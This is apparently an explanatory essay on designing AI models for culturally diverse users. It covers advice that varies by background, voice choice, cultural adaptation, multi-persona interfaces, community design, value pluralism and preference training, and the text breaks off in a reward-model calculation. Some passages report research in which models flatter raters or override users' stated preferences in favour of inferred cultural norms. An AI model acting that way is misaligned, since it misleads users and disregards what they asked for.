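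Inferring someone's background would make matters worse. Given the inconsistent effects that Tonneau and colleagues found, two sisters with the same problem could get different advice, without knowing why, because one gave her name and the other wrote in dialect.

### When a different answer is worse service

An assistant should give everyone the same general facts, even when a community often believes something else. Bosco and colleagues cite research in which some older African Americans thought dementia was a normal part of ageing. An assistant that agreed with them might sound familiar and sympathetic, but it could discourage someone from seeing a doctor about a failing memory. An assistant can use examples its listeners will recognise, or point them to a doctor they trust, while still telling them that dementia is not a normal part of ageing.

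The same applies to the focus-group participant's belief in a separate cholesterol baseline for Black people. The American Heart Association's current formulas for cardiovascular risk do not include race. An assistant that adopted the participant's baseline would satisfy the request for race-specific advice but might leave a dangerous cholesterol level untreated. It would do better to explain what the reading means and ask about blood pressure, smoking and diabetes, which also affect the risk.

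Personal facts justify different answers, sometimes very different ones, since a potassium-based salt substitute may help one user and endanger another. Group statistics can be a reason to ask a question or suggest a test, especially when records are poor, but they should rarely replace the person's own answer or a doctor's measurement. Where race itself determines what someone is entitled to, as with the corrected waiting times, leaving it out is also bad service. The assistant can mention the policy, and whom it covers, to everyone who asks about kidney transplants, so that nobody has to disclose their race to hear about it.

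Differences in users' own priorities justify the widest variation in advice. If the woman in Mumbai says that caring for her father at home matters more to her than her career, the assistant should help her plan for that, as it should for a woman in Chicago who says the same. If a woman in either city has not stated her priorities, the assistant can describe the main options and their drawbacks and ask what matters most to her and her father.

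## Five ways to design an assistant for people who differ

An assistant can ask one woman what matters most to her and her father, but a company has to design the product before it knows who will use it. Researchers in human-computer interaction have tried five approaches: removing cultural content, letting users choose, adapting the system to a user's background, showing several voices at once, and building a version with a particular community. Which approach makes sense depends partly on what people want an AI system to be, and that seems to differ across cultures too.

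### Control, connection and culture

Psychologists distinguish between an *independent* model of the self, in which a person stands apart from their surroundings and acts on them, and an *interdependent* model, in which a person is part of their surroundings and adjusts to them. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these models predict people's preferences for AI. It surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one imagined use of AI, such as running a home or protecting endangered species. They then rated how important it was to control the system and to feel connected to it, and chose between paired descriptions of an ideal AI.

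| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| AI should have feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| AI should need care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| AI should take part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |

African Americans valued control about as much as European Americans did but valued connection more, so a warmer assistant that acted without asking would give many Black users only part of what they want. This fits Green and colleagues' focus groups, in which everyone wanted the assistant to ask permission before it started anything.

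The averages say little about any one person. If the ratings in two groups follow bell curves with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the chance that a random member of group 1 gives a higher rating than a random member of group 2 is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For the importance of connection, this gives about 79% for a Chinese participant against a European American, but only 62% for an African American against a European American, where 50% would mean no difference. (The figures are rough, because participants could only give whole numbers from 1 to 5.) Knowing someone's race would be weak evidence of how warm they want an assistant to be.

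The Chinese participants were younger than the others, and 70% of them were men. The cultural differences remained when Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but other differences between the samples could partly explain them. Participants also described an imaginary system, and may treat a real one differently.

Other research supports the contrast between China and the United States. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024), an analysis of about a million social media discussions, found that Chinese users saw voice-based agents as warmer and more competent, while Americans took a more functional view. Some adaptation may happen without anyone designing it. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that OpenAI's GPT gave more interdependent answers in Chinese than in English. This difference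 would not help African Americans, who would usually speak English to it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that few studies compare cultures directly on this question, so the result for African Americans needs to be replicated.

### Remove the cultural markers

A design team can remove whatever signals a particular culture, such as novels, metaphors and pictures, and keep only the function. Green and colleagues did this when they cut the books and the flower garden from their recovery programme. Users have nothing to set up, and the company doesn't need to know anything about them.

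The case for that redesign is based on complaints about the old content rather than a comparison of the two screens. An experiment with a different purpose comes closer to such a comparison. In *Improving Performance, Perceived Usability, and Aesthetics with Culturally Adaptive User Interfaces*, Reinecke and Bernstein (2011) gave 41 people living in Switzerland two versions of a to-do list application, a plain one with few colours and one adapted to the participant's cultural background. Twelve people (29%) preferred the plain version, and participants praised its simplicity ten times in their comments, compared with once for the adapted versions.

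But the plain version was the one designed for Americans, so it wasn't neutral. Reinecke and Bernstein took their design rules from earlier research, and those rules used colour sparingly for people from individualist countries. The United States had the highest individualism score. Four participants found the result very formal, as though someone had designed it for work. Ge and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey. About 79% of European Americans wanted AI to remain an impersonal algorithm, compared with 64% of African Americans and 34% of Chinese participants. A team that strips an assistant down until it feels neutral may therefore build the version that one group prefers.

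Removing cultural references works best when they are decorative. A breathing exercise doesn't need Jane Austen, but an assistant that knew nothing about particular cuisines would be no help with a gumbo recipe. Removal also doesn't help people who wanted more of their own culture in the product.

### Let users choose the voice and style

Most assistants already offer a menu of voices. Designers can add options for age, race, pace or formality, or let people describe the voice they want.

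In *'No, not that voice again!'* (Pradhan, Erete and colleagues, 2025), older adults customised an assistant's human-like characteristics, including age, gender and race. Participants associated stereotypes and assumptions with these characteristics, and they had their own reasons for changing them or leaving them alone. So a menu doesn't get rid of stereotypes and may pass them from the designer to the user, especially if the options have labels such as "older Black woman", because the user then has to imagine what such a person sounds like. Unlabelled recordings would let users react to an actual voice, although they may still make assumptions about the speaker.

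Listening to recordings takes time, though. A menu with three ages, three genders, five accents and four speaking styles has 180 combinations, and playing five seconds of each would take 15 minutes. Someone who has just come home from hospital is unlikely to listen to them all.

Designers could instead match the voice to the user automatically, but people don't always prefer a voice like their own. *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* (2023) reports an experiment with 401 people in which researchers varied the pitch, speed and volume of a voice to change its personality. According to NJIT, the university of the study's leader, Eugene Cho Snyder, one group chose among five voices, a second was given random voices but believed they had been matched to their personalities, and a control group was also given random voices. Most people preferred the higher, faster and louder voices that sound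 extroverted. Extroverts liked an extroverted voice, but introverts had no preference, so giving them quiet voices would have been a mistake.

The voices in this experiment also read out misinformation about COVID-19. Half of the unvaccinated participants who heard a matching personality said they would now get vaccinated, although the researchers had expected people to believe the misinformation more readily from a voice like their own. Only 108 participants were unvaccinated, and the researchers want the study repeated before anyone applies the result. It is still a reason to test how a well-liked voice affects people's judgement, as well as how much they enjoy it.

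Choosing a voice also requires people to describe a sound in words. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg, Lewis and colleagues (2026) studied people with speech impairments who talk through a device. The choice matters more to them than to someone picking a voice for Alexa, because other people hear the device's voice as theirs. Most of the 53 people surveyed in eight countries thought their current voice worked adequately, but a majority rated it poorly for ease of personalisation. For interviews with six users, the team built a tool that asks guided questions about a person's culture and then generates several voices to try, so users don't have to write a description from scratch.

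Weinberg lost the ability to speak at fifteen, in Argentina, and his first device offered only Mexican Spanish or the Spanish of Spain. More than ten years later, he refined an AI-generated voice until it sounded Argentine. But ElevenLabs, which supplied the voice, still controlled it, and after the company updated its model, the accent sometimes shifted in the middle of a sentence.

A menu also leaves the default in place for everyone who never opens the settings.

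### Infer the user's background and adapt

An assistant can instead adjust itself, using either what people say about their background or what it infers from their voice, name or behaviour. Reinecke and Bernstein's to-do application, MOCCA, took the more open approach of asking new users where they lived, where else they had lived and for how long.

MOCCA combined these answers with scores for each country from Geert Hofstede, who had compared IBM employees around the world on dimensions such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. The user's score on each dimension was an average of their countries' scores, weighted by time:

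$$D = \sum_{c} s_c \, \frac{m_c}{m}$$

Here $s_c$ is the score of country $c$, $m_c$ is the number of months the user spent there, and $m$ is the user's age in months. Suppose a 30-year-old spent 20 years in the United States, which scores 91 for individualism, and ten in a hypothetical country that scores 40. Their score is 74. MOCCA's rules then turned the scores into a design. For instance, people with low individualism scores got more colourful screens.

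Participants took an average of 215 seconds to finish three tasks with their adapted version, 22% less than the 276 seconds they took with the American one. They also made 69% fewer errors, and 66% preferred the adapted version overall.

These gains are large, but the experiment can't show that matching the user's culture produced them. No participant tried a version adapted to someone else, and Reinecke and Bernstein acknowledge that participants might have liked another person's version just as much. If culture were the main cause, people from Western countries should have been much less likely than others to prefer the adapted version to the American design. Yet 68% of them preferred it, compared with 74% of people from Asia and Latin America. Perhaps most participants simply found the adapted screens clearer or more attractive.

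The formula also does not account for differences within a country. A Black American and a White American who had never lived abroad would get identical screens, so MOCCA could not have addressed the complaints about White-sounding voices or the lack of Black books.

Language models can adapt the wording as well as the screen. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) gave Japanese and American participants AI drafts in either a high-context style, which leaves more for the reader to infer, or a more explicit low-context style. Japanese participants kept more of the high-context drafts, with an average reliance score of 0.904, compared with 0.869 for the low-context drafts. Americans averaged 0.945 for the low-context drafts and 0.937 for the high-context ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In every condition, people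 kept most of what the AI had written, so a company can't count on users to correct a draft in the wrong style. Their acceptance of a draft is also poor evidence that the system inferred their background correctly.

A model that has been told about a person's culture may also give it too much weight. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested models on scenarios in which a personal preference conflicted with a cultural expectation. The models allowed the preference in only 0.8% to 34.2% of their answers, depending on the model family. Following custom is sometimes the considerate choice, but an assistant with this tendency could infer someone's background and use it to overrule their request.

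Guessing identity from a voice adds errors of its own. Suppose that 12% of users belong to a community, and that a classifier correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else (all invented figures). The share of flagged users who really belong to the community is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.12}{0.9 \times 0.12 + 0.1 \times 0.88} \approx 55\%$$

Almost half the people who received the tailored version would be outside the community. The errors probably wouldn't be random. A classifier that detected African American English would miss Black users who don't speak it and flag people of other races who grew up with it. In a shared kitchen, it might also adapt the assistant to whoever spoke last.

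Even a correct guess reduces the user's privacy. The software has to analyse the voice of anyone who talks to the device, including visitors who never agreed to it. The company then holds a record of each person's probable race or origin. It could sell that record or use it for advertising, and the user may never see it. One participant in the focus groups feared that her data would be sold in this way. In NJIT's account of the voice experiment, Snyder warns against unfair or opaque uses of voice data and wants assistants to negotiate its use with people more openly. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (LaRubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) describes older adults as having to weigh usability against privacy and their own agency.

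Asking openly, as MOCCA did, avoids much of this. Users know what the company has learned, can decline to answer and can correct a mistake. The answers may still lead to a stereotype, but users can trace where it came from.

### Show several voices or answers at once

Ghosh and colleagues propose *multi-persona interfaces*, which present several characters to the user at the same time, whereas the approaches so far all give one answer in one voice. Their mock-up has a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher, each replying to the same question from a different angle. The user can compare the replies and follow up on any of them. One model would typically generate all the replies.

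Ghosh and colleagues list eight design choices:

- how many personas there are
- how much they differ
- how the screen presents them
- how far users can change them
- whether the cast changes during a conversation
- how each persona is labelled
- whose contribution comes first or counts most
- who decides which personas exist

They look to role-playing games to decide how many personas to use. These games typically keep three to five voices active because players can hold only so much in mind. Their paper is a review and research agenda with no participants, so it didn't test whether people would think harder or just pick the persona they already agree with.

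The closest evidence they cite is a 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues on contested topics such as self-driving cars and violent video games. Groups of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, and younger and less educated people were more susceptible. Using several agents could help if they really disagree. If they all lean the same way, they could sway the user more than one adviser would, and a company could use a group that only looks varied to push people towards a conclusion.

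Giving one model several names may not produce much variety, either. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a creativity test in which several agents discussing a task in different roles did better than a single agent working through the same roles by itself. The test didn't measure advice, but the result raises doubts about a design in which one model usually plays every role.

Personas that stand for communities may also misrepresent them. In another study cited in the review, researchers compared four language models' simulated answers with real survey responses from Egypt and the United States. The simulations were less accurate for women, younger people and people of lower social class or education. An "older Black woman" persona could therefore give confident answers on behalf of people whose views the model reproduces badly. It might also present one opinion as the whole group's, even though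 members of a single focus group disagreed about Redd Foxx.

Several answers are much easier to compare on a screen than by ear. At 160 words a minute, four 80-word replies take two minutes to hear. One layout that Ghosh and colleagues suggest, a main voice with dissent available on demand, would suit a loudspeaker better. But the main voice is again a default that somebody has to choose.

The approach makes the most sense for questions about priorities. The woman deciding how to care for her father might benefit from hearing the case for moving him in and the case for paying a carer. If she asked whether a potassium-based salt substitute was safe with his kidney disease, a debate between an Optimist and a Skeptic could make a medical fact look like a matter of opinion.

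### Build a version with and for a community

In *participatory design*, the people who will use a product help decide what it should do, as well as commenting on what designers have already built. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that users and others affected by a model should take part from the first ideas through evaluation and deployment. They note that most users currently have little influence over how developers create these models. Those affected can include people who never use the product. For example, Singh and Martin-Hammond worked with family caregivers as well as older adults in *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*.

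For *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) invited 16 people in Pittsburgh who had had bad experiences with voice assistants to take part in sessions, giving priority to those who identified with more than one culture or language. Each person described a frustrating exchange, then drew the assistant as a person and explained the drawing. One woman drew the harm she had experienced as red sparks bursting out of the figure. Wenzel and Kaufman used drawing partly to give up some of the researcher's power, since participants who explain their own pictures decide what is worth discussing.

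From these sessions and earlier psychological research, they identified six kinds of harm that follow from poor recognition. They suggested that after an error, an assistant could occasionally affirm the user's identity, show more cultural sensitivity, and direct blame away from the user. A company could add such replies without waiting for a better recogniser. But the designs are preliminary, and affirming someone's identity straight after an error could easily sound patronising. Repeating Wenzel's earlier experiment with scripted mistakes, this time with these replies, would show whether the replies protect Black users' self-esteem.

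Some projects have involved Black communities beyond a single session. A community advisory board guided the dementia tools that Bosco and colleagues tested, but participants didn't try a version made without the board, so the study can't establish how much its advice improved the tools. So far, the evidence about what Black participants object to is stronger than the evidence that a community-built assistant serves them better.

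People invited to a design workshop may not be able to take part equally. Christina Harrington, who led the study of lower-income older adults in Chicago and Detroit, and her colleagues have argued that the standard workshop is an affluent and privileged activity. It asks people to imagine new technology using unfamiliar materials, often for researchers whose institutions have a poor history in the neighbourhood. Asking for personal stories can also do harm when the stories are painful and the researchers leave soon afterwards.

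The studies in this field partly support the criticism. The focus groups met over Zoom and consisted mostly of graduates. Wenzel and Kaufman put up flyers in libraries and at public transport stations as well as on two campuses, but held the sessions in a university laboratory. Researchers would probably reach a wider range of participants if they met people in a familiar place, paid them properly, started from problems they already have, and returned with the finished design and let them reject it.

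All this makes community design slow and expensive, and a separate version needs further work each time the company updates the main product. If the company neglects that work, members of the community end up with an older assistant. The company can also use the separate version as an excuse not to improve the main one, even though many Black users will never switch. Developers can train separate models for separate communities, but that doesn't settle who counts as a member or who may speak for the rest.

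### Comparing the approaches

A company can combine these approaches to offset some of their weaknesses. If members of a community record and approve the voices on a menu, a user is less likely to find a caricature there. A few optional questions at set-up can replace guesses based on someone's voice. The table covers each approach separately, and its entries are judgements because no experiment has compared all five.

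| Approach | Effort for the user | Data needed | Risk of stereotyping | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cultural markers | None | None about the user | Low, but one culture's style may pass as neutral | The design team |
| Let users choose | Moderate to high, mostly at the start | The user's settings | Moderate, through labels and the range of voices | The user, within the company's menu |
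| Infer and adapt | Low, until the user has to correct a mistake | Background, voice or behaviour | High, especially if the inference is hidden | The company, unless users can see and change the result |
| Show several voices | High, in every conversation | Little about the user, but good evidence about any group a persona represents | High for personas based on groups, lower for roles such as a fact checker | Whoever picks the personas |
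| Build with a community | High for those who take part, low for later users | Members' time, experiences and often recordings | Lower if members can reject designs, but a few may stand in for all | Shared, if the community has a real veto |

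## Whether findings about voices carry over to values

Researchers have compared a model's values to an accent since at least 2022. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 texts from several countries that expressed strong values. They found that some of those values changed in the model's output, in some cases towards views that dominate in the United States. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) returns to this experiment and explains that the "accent" is a moral and cultural framing, unrelated to pronunciation.

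If the comparison between voices and values holds, evidence about voices is also evidence about values, and the case for offering several voices also supports offering several sets of values.

### The argument in four steps

1. A single default accent serves some users badly.
2. A default set of values resembles a default accent, because a few people chose it and it seems neutral to them.
3. Those shared features are the reason a single default accent serves some users badly.
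4. Therefore, a single default set of values serves a diverse population badly.

People who make this argument tend to leave out premise 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because two things can have the same origin and different effects.

The evidence for Premise 1 is stronger for how assistants recognize speech than for how they speak. In Wenzel and colleagues' experiment, recognition errors made Black participants more self-conscious. But speakers of African American English who compared written suggestions preferred Standard American English on average, so a default in the majority's dialect doesn't always make an assistant less appealing to them. Most of this evidence comes from Black Americans.

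A language model can misrepresent a speaker's values, which is roughly equivalent to a voice assistant mishearing their words. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a speech about duty to one's family and gets a summary about personal choice. The model had the correct text but lost the speaker's meaning. Johnson and colleagues looked for changes of this kind, but their test was exploratory and used a model from 2020. Newer models may summarise more faithfully.

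Premise 2 is half right. Values seem neutral to the people who hold them, and Johnson and colleagues compare such people to fish that don't see the water. But a company picks a synthetic voice deliberately, while many of a model's values come from its training text without anyone choosing them. English made up over 93% of GPT-3's training text and is the first language of about 5% of people. Developers then add deliberate choices through preference training and model specifications. Because many of the values weren't chosen, the accusation that a few people imposed their values on everyone is weaker, but the complaint about the values the model ends up with is not.

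A model can also learn a local language without reflecting local values. Agarwal and colleagues cite research that found models built for particular regions "fluent but foreign" because they still reflected American values. A company that gives its assistant an Indian accent may therefore believe it has adapted the product to India when it has changed only the sound.

Populations differ in their values. Agarwal and colleagues used a simple statistical model to identify which country each of 500 people came from (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe) based on their survey answers. The model was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But it had each person's answers to the whole survey. Someone's country can be easy to guess from dozens of answers even if their view on any one question is hard to predict.

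Premise 3 is the weakest. If ten thousand people from every region of the United States voted on a default accent, the winner would still sound foreign to someone in Lagos. The mismatch causes the trouble, no matter who chose the accent. A company can fix a mismatch in accents by adding another voice, but whether it can fix a mismatch in values by adding another set of values depends on how values differ from accents.

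### What carries over

No default is neutral, for voices or for values. If someone asks whether their father should move in with them, an assistant has to give some weight to independence and some to family duty. Listing the options without recommending one doesn't fully avoid this weighing, because the assistant still decides which options to list and which to put first.

People tend not to notice a default that fits them, while everyone else has to work around it. With speech, they repeat themselves or code-switch. With advice, a man of thirty who lives with his parents by choice may have to explain that he isn't asking how to move out. The neighbourhood recommendations in Kantharuban and colleagues' study followed this pattern, since only users who weren't White had something to gain by mentioning their race. Much less is known about how often users have to explain their values than about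 how often they have to repeat themselves.

### Where an accent and a moral verdict differ

Unlike accents, pieces of advice can contradict each other. Suppose a brother and sister disagree about whether to sell their mother's house. An assistant can speak to each of them in a different accent, but if it tells each one that they alone are entitled to decide, it has given at least one of them bad advice. Some apparent conflicts only reflect different circumstances. "Live with your parents" may be right in a country with small pensions and wrong in one with generous ones. Conflicts that remain when the circumstances are the same are harder to resolve.

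An accent also can't be false, though a company can label a voice wrongly, as ElevenLabs did with many of its "Indian" voices. Moral views, however, often rest on factual claims that can be wrong. Philosophers dispute whether moral judgements themselves are true or false, but a father who hits his son because he thinks it will do no lasting harm is relying on a claim that researchers can test.

The most important difference between voices and values is who bears the consequences of a user's choice. A choice of accent rarely affects anyone outside the room, but advice about a child, a spouse or a vote can affect people who never see the conversation. Ziems and colleagues call such people indirect stakeholders, and give the example of patients whose doctor uses a language model to take notes. Letting users choose a voice is easy to justify because they choose for themselves, but that justification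 doesn't cover choices they make for somebody else.

So the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one in step 4. A single default set of values will fit some users worse than others, and the users it fits worse will do extra work. That is a good reason to make defaults visible and easy to override, but it doesn't show that each community should have its own defaults.

### Pluralism without relativism

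Value pluralism is the view that there are many genuine values. The main texts on it don't support the further claim that each community's values are right for that community, which someone might use to try to close this gap.

Isaiah Berlin opposed monism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* summarises as three claims: every genuine question has exactly one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. Berlin thought that genuine values such as liberty and equality, or mercy and justice, can conflict even when nobody has misunderstood them, and that no general rule settles which should take priority.

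*Relativism* is the view that moral claims are right or wrong only relative to a culture or a person. In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, an extract from his last essay, Berlin (1998) wrote, "I am not a relativist". He rejected the idea that preferring kindness to concentration camps is like preferring coffee with milk. He thought that human values were objective, because they belong to human nature, and limited in number ("let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26"). Anyone with enough imagination could therefore understand why another person pursued a value they didn't share, without approving of it. Berlin could see how people with enough false beliefs might become Nazis, but he thought that others had to fight them, by war if necessary.

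The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) makes the same distinction, holding that pluralism doesn't imply that all value systems are equally true. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, adds that pluralists accept rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) applies a similar idea to machines, with a moral threshold that excludes unacceptable options. Writers on AI don't always distinguish pluralism from relativism. Johnson and colleagues reject relativism because it would leave developers without standards, but they also describe conflicting cultural values as "equally valid", which a relativist could accept.

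Pluralism is harder to separate from relativism than Berlin made it sound. He said that values are *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common measure. If so, choosing between them may come down to personal preference, which is close to what a relativist believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ruth Chang answers that values without a common unit can still be *comparable*. For example, most people would agree that saving a life matters more than keeping a trivial promise, without needing a unit of goodness to compare them. But Berlin sometimes wrote as if no comparison were possible, and on that reading the charge of relativism is difficult to answer.

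*The Specification Trap* (2025) uses incommensurability to object to the whole project of giving a model values. When a system acts, it has to pick one option. It can weigh the values against each other, which assumes the common measure that Berlin denied. It can also break the tie arbitrarily or ask a human every time, which the paper rejects as impractical at scale. Chang's distinction weakens the objection to weighing, since a judgement about one case doesn't require fixed weights for all cases. Asking a human is also much more practical in a conversation, where the person whose life is affected is already present. The objection is stronger when a model acts alone or when its choice affects several people who disagree.

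Pluralism doesn't imply deference to a community's majority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Isaiah Berlin, he acknowledged that values conflict within cultures as well as between them, and denied that tradition could settle those conflicts with authority. The political theorist Steven Lukes mocked such deference as "Liberalism for the liberals, cannibalism for the cannibals". Berlin also admitted that only a minority of people in history had treated liberty as a leading ideal, yet he considered it a genuine value for everyone. If he was right, a survey can measure how many people in a country prize liberty, but not whether liberty is a genuine value for them.

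Berlin thought that culture shapes how people balance their values, and that more than one balance can be acceptable. Under pluralism, advice can therefore vary a good deal between places, but the local majority does not decide whether that advice is acceptable.

### Fair principles when people disagree

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can all regard as fair, even if they accept them for different reasons, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if somebody found the true theory, evidence and reasoning would not persuade everyone else, because people hold a variety of reasonable beliefs about how to live. Building it in anyway would mean imposing it on those who disagreed. A monist could accept both this argument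 and Gabriel's recommendation.

Human rights are one candidate, and Gabriel notes that people have defended them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Rights against being harmed have wide support but give little guidance about which goals to pursue. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

Another approach borrows John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, in which people imagine choosing principles for AI without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, would rule out actions that benefit nobody, and might insist that the technology help the worst-off. He also considers voting, which raises the question of who decides and how.

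These methods work better for setting limits than for giving advice. Someone behind the veil of ignorance might reject an assistant that helps parents hurt their children, because he or she could turn out to be one of the children. The same person would find it much harder to decide whether a stranger's father should move in with her.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks whose interests an aligned system serves. LaCroix uses an idea from economics, the relation between a *principal*, who delegates a task, and an *agent*, who carries it out. An AI system can fail its principals because developers specified its objective badly, because people can't see what it is doing, or because the principals want different things. LaCroix counts everyone a system affects as a principal, whether or not they use it, so an assistant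 that suits a father perfectly could still fail his child. The useful question is then whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

This makes it harder to overlook the child, but it doesn't determine how much weight the child's interests should have. LaCroix treats that as a matter for institutions to negotiate over time.

### The case for local norms

The best argument for following local norms is that advice has to work where the user lives, and that people have a claim to live under principles they have endorsed. Career guidance that assumes everyone puts personal ambition first will be poor guidance for someone who doesn't, even if it looked sound to the raters who approved it. And a company on another continent has no mandate to revise people's principles. A slight tilt in one model, repeated across millions of conversations, could also make cultures more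 alike. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that AI writing tools can make the values in people's writing more uniform. Berlin would have recognised the worry, since he sympathised with the eighteenth-century philosopher Herder, who condemned Rome for crushing other cultures.

Gabriel accepts much of this but gives three reasons why local support is not enough. Oppressive practices can be popular. Communities with decent principles can still come into conflict. And a global technology may be hard to divide into local versions. Gabriel also warns that people adapt their wishes to their circumstances, so those with the fewest opportunities may ask for the least. Even the consent of a community's worst-off members is therefore weak evidence that its norms serve them well.

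The usual advice to a graduate in Jordan who wants a government job might be to have a well-placed relative make a phone call. Using personal connections this way is called *wasta* in Arabic, and in the World Values Survey about nine in ten respondents in Jordan, Iraq, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through it was common. The advice helps a graduate whose uncle works at the ministry get the job over a better-qualified graduate whose family has no connections and who therefore can't use the advice. An assistant that gave everyone this advice would respect the local custom and help the well-connected keep their advantage.

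Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite these figures as evidence that some majority values should not be built into AI. But respondents reported how common the practice was, not whether they approved of it, and many may resent it. A model that inferred local values from local habits could therefore misrepresent the majority as well as harm the minority.

Pretending that hiring is always fair would be no better, because it would mislead both graduates. An assistant can explain how people actually get these jobs, point out posts that require a competitive exam, and help either graduate ask a former teacher for an introduction. It can still refuse to help with a bribe or an invented qualification.

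### The case for common limits

Kazeev and Phan make the strongest case for limits that apply everywhere. They want developers to aim for competence within the bounds of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow cultural variation only where those standards are met. They argue that a model trained to match what people approve of learns to flatter them, and that one trained to match a local majority presents harmful customs as fluent, confident advice. They would still let an assistant adapt its language and manners, and vary its advice where reasonable people differ, such as on how directly to speak or how much to rely on family in old age.

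One objection is that this floor is itself a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from within some tradition, but they reply that each requirement has an external test. People can check accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the model represents as likely, and lawfulness against whether authorities apply rules predictably. By contrast, researchers can only find out what a community thinks about gender roles by adding up opinions.

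The reply is convincing for accuracy but much less so for lawfulness. Kazeev and Phan cite a 2023 report that consensual same-sex activity is a crime in 67 countries. A government could enforce such a law predictably against everybody it covers, and the law would still be oppressive. An assistant that refused to help a gay user in one of these countries find a partner might be accurate, honest and law-abiding. Kazeev and Phan say that respecting the rule of law doesn't mean obeying every statute, but their four requirements don't specify what should protect this user instead. Human rights might, as Gabriel suggests, but developers who adopt them are making a moral commitment and have to defend it as one.

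### Sorting style, taste, contested values and common limits

A developer can use the steps below, in order, to decide whether a behaviour may vary between users. These steps combine Kazeev and Phan's tiers with the differences between accents and verdicts.

1. Would any of the options state something false, or help to cause serious harm to someone who hasn't agreed to it? If so, a *common limit* rules out that option for everyone.
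2. Do the remaining options leave the facts and the recommendation unchanged? If so, the difference is one of *style*.
3. If the content does change, can each user have their own choice without giving anyone else a serious reason to object? If so, it is a matter of *taste*.
4. Anything left is a *contested value*.

An assistant could explain a breathing exercise in either AAE or SAE. The exercise is the same and neither version is false or harmful, so the difference is one of style and the user can choose. The question about falsehood comes first because some changes only look like style. For example, an assistant that translates a wedding invitation and calls a man's husband his "friend" to suit local opinion has changed the facts.

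The choice of books that an assistant reads aloud between exercises affects content as well as style. It is still a matter of taste, because one patient can listen to Jane Austen and another to a Black author without either having grounds for complaint. An assistant can therefore follow what each listener asks for.

Suppose a student asks whether to study medicine, as her parents want, or music. Both answers are compatible with the facts and neither seriously harms anyone, but her parents are paying and have a reason to object. The choice depends on contested values. As with the question of caring for a father, the assistant can set out the drawbacks of each option and ask about her priorities, but it shouldn't just agree with whatever she says first. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that respecting pluralism means keeping real disagreement visible, and that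 users should be able to tell whether a system changed its view for a reason or only to please them.

Finally, a father asks how hard he should hit his six-year-old for lying. Kazeev and Phan report that hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. But the child hasn't agreed to it, and the World Health Organization links physical punishment to developmental and mental-health harms. A limit common to all countries therefore rules out instructions for hitting, but the assistant can still take the father's worry about honesty seriously and suggest other ways to deal with a lie. Some parents will reply that a light smack does no serious harm. The test doesn't end that argument, but it shifts the question from what a community believes to what happens to the child, which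 evidence can help answer.

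## Training one model on the preferences of many groups

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to take a good job in another city when their parents are getting old. Answer A recommends taking the job and visiting often. Answer B recommends staying close and looking for work nearby. Neither answer is false or dangerous, and the choice also affects the parents, so the question involves a contested value. The assistant could ask what matters most to the user, but developers have already trained it to lean one way, using the choices of raters who may have disagreed themselves.

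### From raters' choices to a model's answer

In preference training, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then usually build a *reward model*, a program that scores answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which one raters will pick. The standard formula makes the chance that a rater chooses A over B a logistic function of that difference:

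$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the raters belong to group 1 and pick A (take the job) 90% of the time. The other 20% belong to group 2 and pick A only 20% of the time. The reward model receives the choices without the groups, so it fits the pooled rate:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76, \qquad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.76}{0.24} \approx 1.15$$

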